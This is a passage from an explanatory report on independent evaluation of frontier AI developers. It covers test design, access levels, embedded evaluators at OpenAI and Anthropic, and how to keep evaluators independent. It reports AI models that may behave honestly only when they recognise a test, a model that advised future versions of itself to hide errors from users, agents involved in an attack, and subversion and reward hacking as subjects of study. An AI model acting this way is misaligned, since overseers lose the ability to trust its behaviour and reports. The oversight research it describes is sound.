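### 7. Let the developer correct errors, but not veto the result

The model's developer is often the first to notice that the tester used the wrong tool format or gave the model an impossible task. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publishing them in 2025. The American and British AI safety institutes also shared their findings on o1 with OpenAI before the model's release in December 2024, according to NIST.

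But a developer has little reason to point out errors that make its model look better. In the grader example, Model B's developer might object that the grader wrongly flagged 49 safe answers. If the tester removed only those flags, Model B's rate would fall to 1.8% while Model A's stayed at 2.8%. Model A would look worse, although the two models are equally safe. The tester therefore has to apply any correction to both models.

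The tester can send the developer the transcripts, the settings and the grader's instructions, with a deadline for written objections. The tester then decides which objections to accept and rechecks every model by the same rule. If the two sides still disagree, the report can include the developer's objection next to the result.

### 8. Publish what a reader needs to judge the test

OpenAI's playbook recommends that reports of outside evaluations cover the following, as far as security and confidentiality allow:

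| What to publish | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The claim | A comparison of two models may not show the most that either can do |
| The content of the tests | A single label such as "deception" can cover very different tests |
| The system tested | Reasoning, tools, scaffold and safeguards all affect the result |
| The budget | A model may succeed with more time, text or attempts |
| The methods of elicitation | A weak set-up can hide an ability |
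| The checks for errors | Shortcuts, refusals, contamination and deliberate failure can all distort a score |

The playbook also suggests reporting the expected cost per success where possible. Suppose a model completes a cyberattack in only 5% of attempts. If each attempt costs $20, a success costs $400 on average, which many criminals could afford.

These are good requirements and would expose most of the problems described above. OpenAI stands to benefit from them, because a detailed account of a test helps a developer dispute a bad result. The same details also let outsiders judge whether the objection is fair.

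The playbook deals mainly with tests of ability and safeguards. OpenAI says in a footnote that the playbook does not try to settle how outsiders should test what models tend to do, which was the main subject of the 2025 exercise. The advice to use the strongest set-up does not transfer well to such tests. Testers can reasonably push a model as hard as possible to see whether it can write a computer virus, but in a test of tendencies, enough pressure may produce misbehaviour that would hardly ever occur in normal use. A report on a model's tendencies should therefore also describe how much pressure the tester applied and what harmless options the model had.

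### When a model recognises the test

Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately fail if it understood that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model answered correctly anyway. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of these runs the model's reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison runs, so it may have been honest only because it suspected a test.

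A comparison between rivals can be unfair if one model recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose that two models each misbehave in 10% of cases when they suspect nothing and never misbehave when they suspect a test. If Model A recognises 80% of tests and Model B recognises 40%, Model A will misbehave in 2% of tests and Model B in 6%, and Model A will look safer only because it recognises more tests.

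Models differ in how well they can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. The score is roughly the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

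Even this measurement can be unfair to one side. Questions that bring out the ability well in one model can work badly on another. Conversations written by Claude models also looked more like real use to every model, including those from other companies. Li and colleagues therefore choose the questions separately for each model and recommend using real conversations from the same model family.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link a model's remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which researchers changed how readily a model complied with harmful requests by manipulating its internal representation of being tested. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for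 Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that such remarks have little effect on what reasoning models do. A model may also behave worse when it recognises a test, because it realises that its actions have no real consequences.

A tester should at least count how often each model appears to recognise the test, and report its behaviour with and without those runs. Excluding those runs does not fully solve the problem of test recognition, because the scenarios that most tempt a model to misbehave may also look the most like tests. A count based on a model's written remarks also misses cases where it recognises a test but doesn't write that down. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it could not read their private reasoning, where many such remarks would have appeared.

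If a model recognizes tests too often, the tester may have to withhold a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

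## Deciding what an evaluator may see

Evaluators can judge only the evidence they can see, and every outside evaluation has gaps. Anthropic, for example, had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. The developer and evaluator should therefore agree first on the claim they want to check, then on the access needed to check it.

### Matching access to the claim

The table goes roughly from the access that costs a developer least to the access that costs it most.

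| Claim to check | Access the evaluator needs | What the evaluator may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The product refuses dangerous requests | The public API or app | What the model could do if someone got past the filters |
| The model is too weak to help with a serious attack | The model without safeguards | Abilities that better elicitation would bring out |
| The model isn't behaving well just because it recognises a test | Its private reasoning text | Anything the model does not write down |
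| Training did not reward deception | Checkpoints, training data and reward records | Why staff chose to train it that way |
| The developer's argument that a risk is low is sound | Internal documents and answers to questions | Problems that nobody wrote down |
| The company follows its own safety rules | Staff and their message channels | Whatever staff say only in person |

A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model that the developer saves during training. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. A single checkpoint from shortly before release is mostly useful for learning about the finished model. With a series from the whole training run, an evaluator can also see when a bad habit first appeared and then look for the tasks that rewarded it. Rewards are the scores a model gets in *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever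 scored well.

An AISI test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how testing without safeguards can go wrong. AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests, and gave the agents live internet access so they could work like human attackers. The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a final flag, a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI counts 19 incidents in this evaluation, two with its own model and the rest with another developer's.

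Documents and interviews let an evaluator check a developer's argument as well as its model. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR received existing internal materials, unredacted, and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR could also read the internal models' raw reasoning text and learned about trends in the developers' pace of progress. But METR still relied on what each company chose to send.

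Apollo's current work at OpenAI shows how one evaluation can need several kinds of access. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will assess four claims about *subversion*, meaning covert work by a model against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for it.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it when OpenAI's staff used them.
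4. Someone could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo needs reward records and training data to check the first claim. To check the second, it has to run its own tests on the models. To check the fourth, it needs the models' reasoning and the monitors that read it.

The third claim depends on how many records Apollo can examine and who picks them. Suppose an evaluator reads *n* randomly chosen sessions and finds no attempt at subversion. If the true rate of attempts is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. With 3,000 sessions, the limit is 0.1%, so there could still be about 1,000 attempts if the company runs a million sessions. The calculation is invalid if the developer chose the sessions, because they are not a random sample.

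### How much model access is enough

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, which lets an evaluator see only a model's answers, is insufficient for a rigorous audit. They reasoned that an evaluator who can also examine the model's internals can attack it more effectively, interpret it and retrain it. Later experiments gave this argument some support. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. They also cite a study in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that did not.

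Goyal and colleagues studied whether an auditor can make up for missing access with more data or computing power. A neural network processes its input in successive layers, and the hidden layers hold intermediate results that users never see. In their experiments, an auditor with the lowest level of access gets only the model's answer. The next level adds the scores or probabilities behind the answer, and further levels add hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

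The auditor in these experiments is a *probe*, a small neural network that learns to do the audit from examples with known answers. Goyal and colleagues varied three resources: the level of access, the number of queries to the model, and the size of the probe. For each combination, they trained probes of several designs and kept the best score on examples left out of training.

They could then draw *level curves*, which connect combinations that do equally well. If the same curve includes both deep access with few queries and shallow access with many queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other. If deeper access never reduces the number of queries the auditor needs, it adds nothing to that audit.

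The results differed between the three tasks they tried.

**Fairness.** The probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data, with gaps of different sizes, and allowed 4 to 100 queries per estimate. Data and computing power mattered more than access. A simple calculation suggests why data matters. Suppose a lender's model approves about half the applicants in each group, and an auditor sends 50 queries per group and compares the approval rates. The standard error of the gap is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 10 percentage points. To halve it, the auditor needs 400 queries in total instead of 100.

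In the manipulation task, the auditor had to catch a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. A dishonest lender, for example, could send the result for a white applicant when the auditor asks about a black one. Access was decisive, and early hidden layers helped most, perhaps because they retain much of the original input and so reveal a mismatch.

The probe had to distinguish lies from honest replies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, but access to more layers added little. More queries and a larger probe helped modestly. On kinds of lie absent from the probe's training data, deeper access did not always help, though a larger probe still did.

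These results are useful in a negotiation. A developer that won't reveal its model's internals could offer a fairness auditor more queries instead. But more queries would be a poor substitute if the auditor worries that the developer is dishonest.

The exchange rates probably don't carry over to the evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic are arranging. The models in the fairness and manipulation tasks were tiny, and no task used a leading commercial model. The researchers also knew the right answers when they trained the probes, whereas the evaluator of a new model may have no confirmed lies to train them on. Goyal and colleagues point out that better probes might also do more with the same resources. They suggest extending the method to documents and logs, which make up much of what embedded evaluators receive, but they have not yet done so.

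### Six days on site after the Hugging Face attack

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They originally planned a two-day visit at the end of July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they said the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

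The extra visits improved the investigation. The researchers had assumed, for example, that the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a joint project. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the other agents' work. An evaluator who had received a single batch of files might have published the mistake.

Time can be as serious a limit as secrecy. By the end, the researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. Reading full time for six days, each of the three would have had to get through about 72 very long transcripts a day. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details, according to Mother Jones, a magazine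 whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions in advance. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. Goyal and colleagues add that the researchers could not query the main model involved.

This was less than METR thought such an investigation needed. On 28 July, the day before the first visit, METR had published a proposal for outside investigations of incidents. According to The Decoder, its central questions are what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Tom's Guide reports that it calls for transcripts, interviews with employees and a study of the training conditions. The researchers at OpenAI could describe what the agents did and the reasons the agents gave, but without training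 records they could hardly explain why the models came to reason that way.

METR still praised OpenAI for sharing so much in the middle of its own investigation. It also admitted to weighing the risk that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, though it stood by its conclusions.

### What the embedded pilots allow

Embedding began with small exercises. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR and Redwood each had one researcher do similar work at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the building, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

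The arrangements that followed in October and November are mostly larger. The table compares them with that summer exercise.

| Arrangement | People and duration | Models | Documents and data | Contact with staff | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer | Two people, three weeks | OpenAI's system for monitoring agents | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff | Escorts on site; OpenAI's devices only |
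| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can use | Internal tools on a par with those teams | Staff may share information as with a colleague | No customer data or legally privileged material; architecture normally off limits |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected released and unreleased models, with checkpoints | Code, training data, rewards and monitoring records | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Agreed claims, models and periods |
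| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, six weeks | A handful, at least one of them internal | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety cases | No interviews among the listed terms | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| METR at OpenAI | METR researchers, first phase | Checkpoints from one large training run | Transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general offer of talks with responsible staff | That run only |
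| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Models during training | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Few published terms |

#### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, according to CNA. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. The third tier adds employee-like access, and only METR is in it so far.

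The six METR staff have desks and computers at Anthropic. Infobae reports that the company's employees are allowed to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. So an evaluator can follow up on a passing remark without first having to know which documents to request.

The main technical exception is the models' architecture. Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work with other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details if they really matter, after internal approval. To prevent leaks, the six evaluators also cannot discuss their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, so they cannot ask most of METR for a second opinion.

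Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. It concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

#### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI gives each of its four assessors a different task and different access. In general, they may receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, checkpoints and monitoring systems, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

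Apollo has the most detailed terms. It will be able to examine the results of reinforcement learning, with the available reasoning and rewards, and query checkpoints. There is good reason to look at training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says OpenAI itself has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving future versions of itself advice to hide errors from users. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. That promise is valuable, but Apollo would have trouble checking whether OpenAI kept it, since Apollo cannot see what OpenAI leaves out.

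Transluce will check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests find deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without really doing the task. The six-week pilot starts in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can read raw reasoning and use some of its own tests, but that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. If OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

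METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, but only within that run, so finding no problems there would be little evidence about OpenAI's other models. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

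Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Its researchers will analyse the internals of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience". Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomes it. The work may well make the models safer, and Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but it does less than the other three to check OpenAI on the public's behalf.

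### Whether this is employee-like access

Altman promised in September that evaluators would get employee-like access. Critics of the November agreements object most to the limits on whom the evaluators can talk to and what they can read.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the team, Apollo has to involve the company before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be really allowed to talk to employees. She said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

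A simple example shows how an approved list can hide a problem. Suppose that 5 of 200 employees know about a fault and that the company approves 20 of the 200 at random. The chance that none of the five is on the list is

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) × (176/196) ≈ 0.59

So the evaluators would more often than not have nobody to ask. In practice, a company wouldn't choose its list of approved employees at random. The list could be better than a random one if it includes the people who built the system, or worse if it leaves out known critics. An employee with bad news may also keep quiet if management has to be told before the conversation can continue.

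According to Von Arx, none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. These messages are useful because staff did not write them for an evaluator. For example, a company might state in a safety case that a monitor covers every agent, while an engineer mentions an exception in a message that same week. Messages also contain gossip, personal matters and product plans, so a company has decent reasons to limit access. It could open only the channels about training and safety.

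Mother Jones objects to OpenAI's power over the whole arrangement, including its freedom to set different terms for each assessor. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He suspects the company is backing away from the pledge but hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to it.

OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet approved and can request formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that OpenAI was giving "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

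Ahmad's argument is better. Apollo can learn a lot about what training rewarded from checkpoints and reward records, without reading Slack messages. But none of the four tasks is a general check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Evaluators would most need free contact with staff for that kind of check. Amodei had offered embedded evaluators partly for that purpose, and Altman had promised to do the same.

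The lack of a standard is a weaker excuse for limiting access. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic has also acknowledged that the standards for evaluators' access are unsettled. It still gave METR much broader access a month before OpenAI announced its agreements.

In October METR suggested that developers allow private interviews with staff and be open about limits on access, according to CNA. METR also proposed how outsiders could assess the alignment of a developer's unreleased models. Ideally, they would have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI said in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than this proposal.

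The critics are therefore right that the November agreements fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI expects access to deepen, and whether it does should become clearer in 2027. Early that year, after the pilot, Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a fuller assessment with broader access, though they have not settled the details. Transluce has said it will report what access it asked for during the pilot, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

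## Choosing and paying evaluators so that they stay independent

Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI for its pilot, but it hopes to return for the fuller assessment in 2027, so its staff will be assessing a company whose goodwill they still need. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor's independence depends on whether it has to worry that an unfavourable report will lose it future business, as well as on who pays.

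### How an evaluator comes to depend on a developer

A developer can gain influence over its evaluator in several ways:

- It chooses the evaluator, so a reputation for leniency can win work.
- It pays the fee, which matters most to an evaluator with only one or two clients.
- It decides who gets access to its next model.
- It buys other services from the evaluator. Enron paid Arthur Andersen millions for consulting while Andersen audited its accounts, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out.
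- It can hire the evaluator's staff, or buy the whole organisation.

An evaluator that wants to be invited back can favor the developer without lying. Like the developer's own testers, it can stop searching early or call a worrying result preliminary.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce this dependence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how industrial plants got their auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

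From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's air and water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

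Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for new rules in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

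1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

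Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported only 7% of the airborne particle readings at those plants as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
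| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that re-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and re-checks, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, which could no longer choose or pay their auditors. The improvement therefore came from the same firms reporting more honestly, not from more honest firms joining the scheme.

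About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Water pollution accounted for most of the reduction, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over.

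The result for pollution is less certain than the result for reporting. Several plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped such readings, the difference in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they believe the high readings were genuine. They also estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but they call these figures "far from definitive".

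Because each plant got the whole package, the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could take the higher fee and carry on as before if nobody re-checked the work, and a lenient auditor would still attract clients if auditors were not randomly assigned.

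### What AI developers could copy

Gujarat's auditors held state certificates when they filed the false reports. This is a warning for California, where the governor signed laws in September 2026 that set standards for "independent verification organizations" and create a registry of evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), state lawmaker Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. A registry can keep out incompetent evaluators, but a developer could still choose the most lenient evaluator on it.

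Rotation has a similar weakness. Gujarat's three-year limit was evidently not enough while each plant chose the next auditor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotation because evaluators who repeatedly return to the same company may grow too familiar with it.

Re-checks would be easier to introduce. Suppose that an evaluator gains *G*, perhaps a renewed contract, from a falsely reassuring report. A second team repeats the work with probability *r*, notices the problem with probability *d*, and the evaluator then loses *L*. The false report does not pay if

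*L* > *G*/(*rd*)

If a second team re-checks one report in five and always notices a discrepancy, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain. If the team notices only half the time, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. An evaluator whose business depends on its reputation might well lose that much if somebody publishes the discrepancy.

The accuracy bonus is harder to apply to AI evaluation. It could work for tests that two teams can run on the same copy of a model, just as two competent teams measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. But much of an embedded evaluator's work is judging arguments, such as a company's case that its monitoring is good enough. A flat fee is better for that work, because a bonus for agreeing with the second team would reward conventional opinions.

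An AI developer should keep the same evaluator for more than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. The six METR staff at Anthropic will probably take months to learn how the company works. An assignment of two or three years would make use of that knowledge, as long as someone other than Anthropic chose the next evaluator.

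### Who could pay

| Source of money | Example | Main advantage | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fee | Accenture at Anthropic | Quick to arrange | The developer can end or renew the contract |
| No fee, but developer covers computing costs | Transluce at OpenAI | The evaluator has no income to lose | The developer controls access and the computing budget |
| Donations | METR | The evaluator can refuse developers' money | Donors may have interests in AI companies |
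| Levy on all developers | None yet among AI developers | No single company's payment depends on the result | Whoever runs the fund has influence |
| Public money | AISI | Developers have no say in it | Ministers can cut or redirect it |

Evaluators paid by a developer do not always write lenient reports, but Anthropic appears to regard direct payment as a stopgap. In AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the company justified paying Accenture directly by the "importance and urgency of this work" and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

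OpenAI pays for the computing in Transluce's pilot and provides devices and a temporary workspace. This is sensible, since tests of a large model can be expensive and have to run on the company's own systems. But the computing budget limits how many tests the evaluator can run. It would help if the company and the evaluator agreed on a minimum budget before the work starts and published it with the results.

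METR relies on donations. It took in $13.6 million in 2024 and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to CNBC. It says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. AFP reported that critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

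The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman makes a broader version of this criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). METR and Transluce belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. He argues that the members are closely tied to the industry through charities that support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has long worried about AI. He also points to people who move between the organisations. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and then ran a charity's AI programme. A METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

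These ties are conflicts of interest, but they don't show which way an evaluator will err. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic may want favorable reports about it, while one who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe may want alarming ones. Many of these donors probably have both motives. Donations from people with different views would help, and so would a second opinion from an evaluator with other backers.

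A levy on developers would remove the link between one company's payment and one evaluator's income. If developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, for example, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year. Fees from listed companies already fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). But a levy would do little to protect evaluators' independence if each developer could still choose who received its share. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* therefore treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems, and includes the selection of qualified evaluators in distribution. The Gujarat experiment provides no evidence on collection, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

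Government funding would make evaluators fully independent of developers, but CAISI's small budget and political troubles show that it is risky too. A levy managed by an independent board, with public money for the most secret work, seems best. Until such a system exists, an evaluator that charges no fee is preferable to one that does, provided it is able to withdraw from an evaluation.

### Accenture and the evaluators' open letter

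On 18 September 2026, the day that Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 researchers published an open letter on embedded evaluation. The signatories later passed 200. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out what they consider the least that independence requires. An evaluation organisation

- should not belong to a leading AI company or take direction from one
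- should have no other significant commercial business with such companies
- should accept no payment or reward that depends on what it finds

The signatories also want evaluators to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, and they want every leading developer to bring in several organisations with different expertise.

Accenture appears to fail the test on other business. Tom's Guide pointed out that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. If that group earns money when companies adopt Claude, a damaging report on Claude could cost Accenture sales. Enron's auditor had much the same problem. The fee itself does not break the letter's conditions, which rule out only payment that depends on the findings.

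Anthropic argues that Accenture's tests will draw on the firm's experience of helping businesses and governments use AI in many industries, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. The agreement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

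This is a decent argument for hiring Accenture to improve Claude's safeguards, but a weaker one for relying on it to tell the public whether Anthropic keeps its promises, because knowing how businesses use AI doesn't remove the commercial tie. Anthropic's later agreement with METR matters because METR uses its own funds. If the two evaluators examine some of the same claims, readers can see whether the paid one is more lenient.

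### When a developer invests in the evaluator or funds the test

An evaluator's position can change quickly, as Scale AI's did in 2025. When the American institute authorised it to test models in February, Scale said that the government would help create the tests and "independent entities" would run them. It argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing systems. In June, Meta, which develops its own AI models, paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Meta's shares carried no votes, and Scale said that it was still an independent company and would protect its customers' data.

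A non-voting stake may give Meta little say over a particular test. Still, Meta's competitors would have good reason not to give Scale an unreleased model, and readers would have good reason to doubt Scale's verdict on a Meta model. An evaluation contract should require the evaluator to report any such investment immediately, and should let the government or the other party end the work.

The research nonprofit Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems, far more than earlier models. The funding, and OpenAI's access to most of the problems and solutions, became public after that announcement. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about either.

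Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that Epoch should have been more open and said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role earlier. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that Epoch was holding back a separate set to check results. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But outsiders could not check a verbal promise, and the secrecy harmed Epoch's credibility more than the money alone would have. A developer can fund a test without this damage if the evaluator discloses the funder from the start and keeps enough of the answers private.

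Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has investors to satisfy, and Anthropic was among them in 2025. Potential buyers have reportedly shown interest in the company. A developer that bought Goodfire would get its interpretability researchers and whatever they knew about rival models. Even an offer that fails can influence an evaluator, because its owners may avoid offending a likely buyer while the offer is pending. The damage at OpenAI would be limited because Goodfire does little auditing there. Apollo's and METR's findings are supposed to reassure the public, so a developer's takeover of either one should end its engagement.

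### What AEF-1 requires of evaluators

The Forum also has a formal standard for these questions, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). It is meant for outside tests of developers' systems, and Adan and colleagues found it an imperfect fit for some other kinds of evaluation project. In the final report on its OpenAI pilot, Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under.

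People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first article by pointing him to AEF-1, but it did not reassure him. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) goes through AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest and finds a gap in each. The last column of the table below suggests a fix for each gap.

| Subject | AEF-1, according to Bak-Coleman | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
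| Employment | Its check misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers | Cover the previous two years and any offer made during the work |
| Competitors | The evaluator must disclose ownership by a competitor, but no rule expressly bars a competitor's control | Bar evaluators that a competitor controls |
| Family, friends and colleagues | The rules are too lenient | Require disclosure of close relatives' jobs and shares |
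| Future access | The standard cannot stop a developer from using it as a lever | Agree on the next round before the first report appears |
| Donors | They may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies | Publish the relevant stakes of large donors |

To show which conflicts of interest might be missed, he invents an evaluator called Andy, who founded an AI company with his sister. Their father invested in it. Andy gives his sister his shares, leaves the company, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

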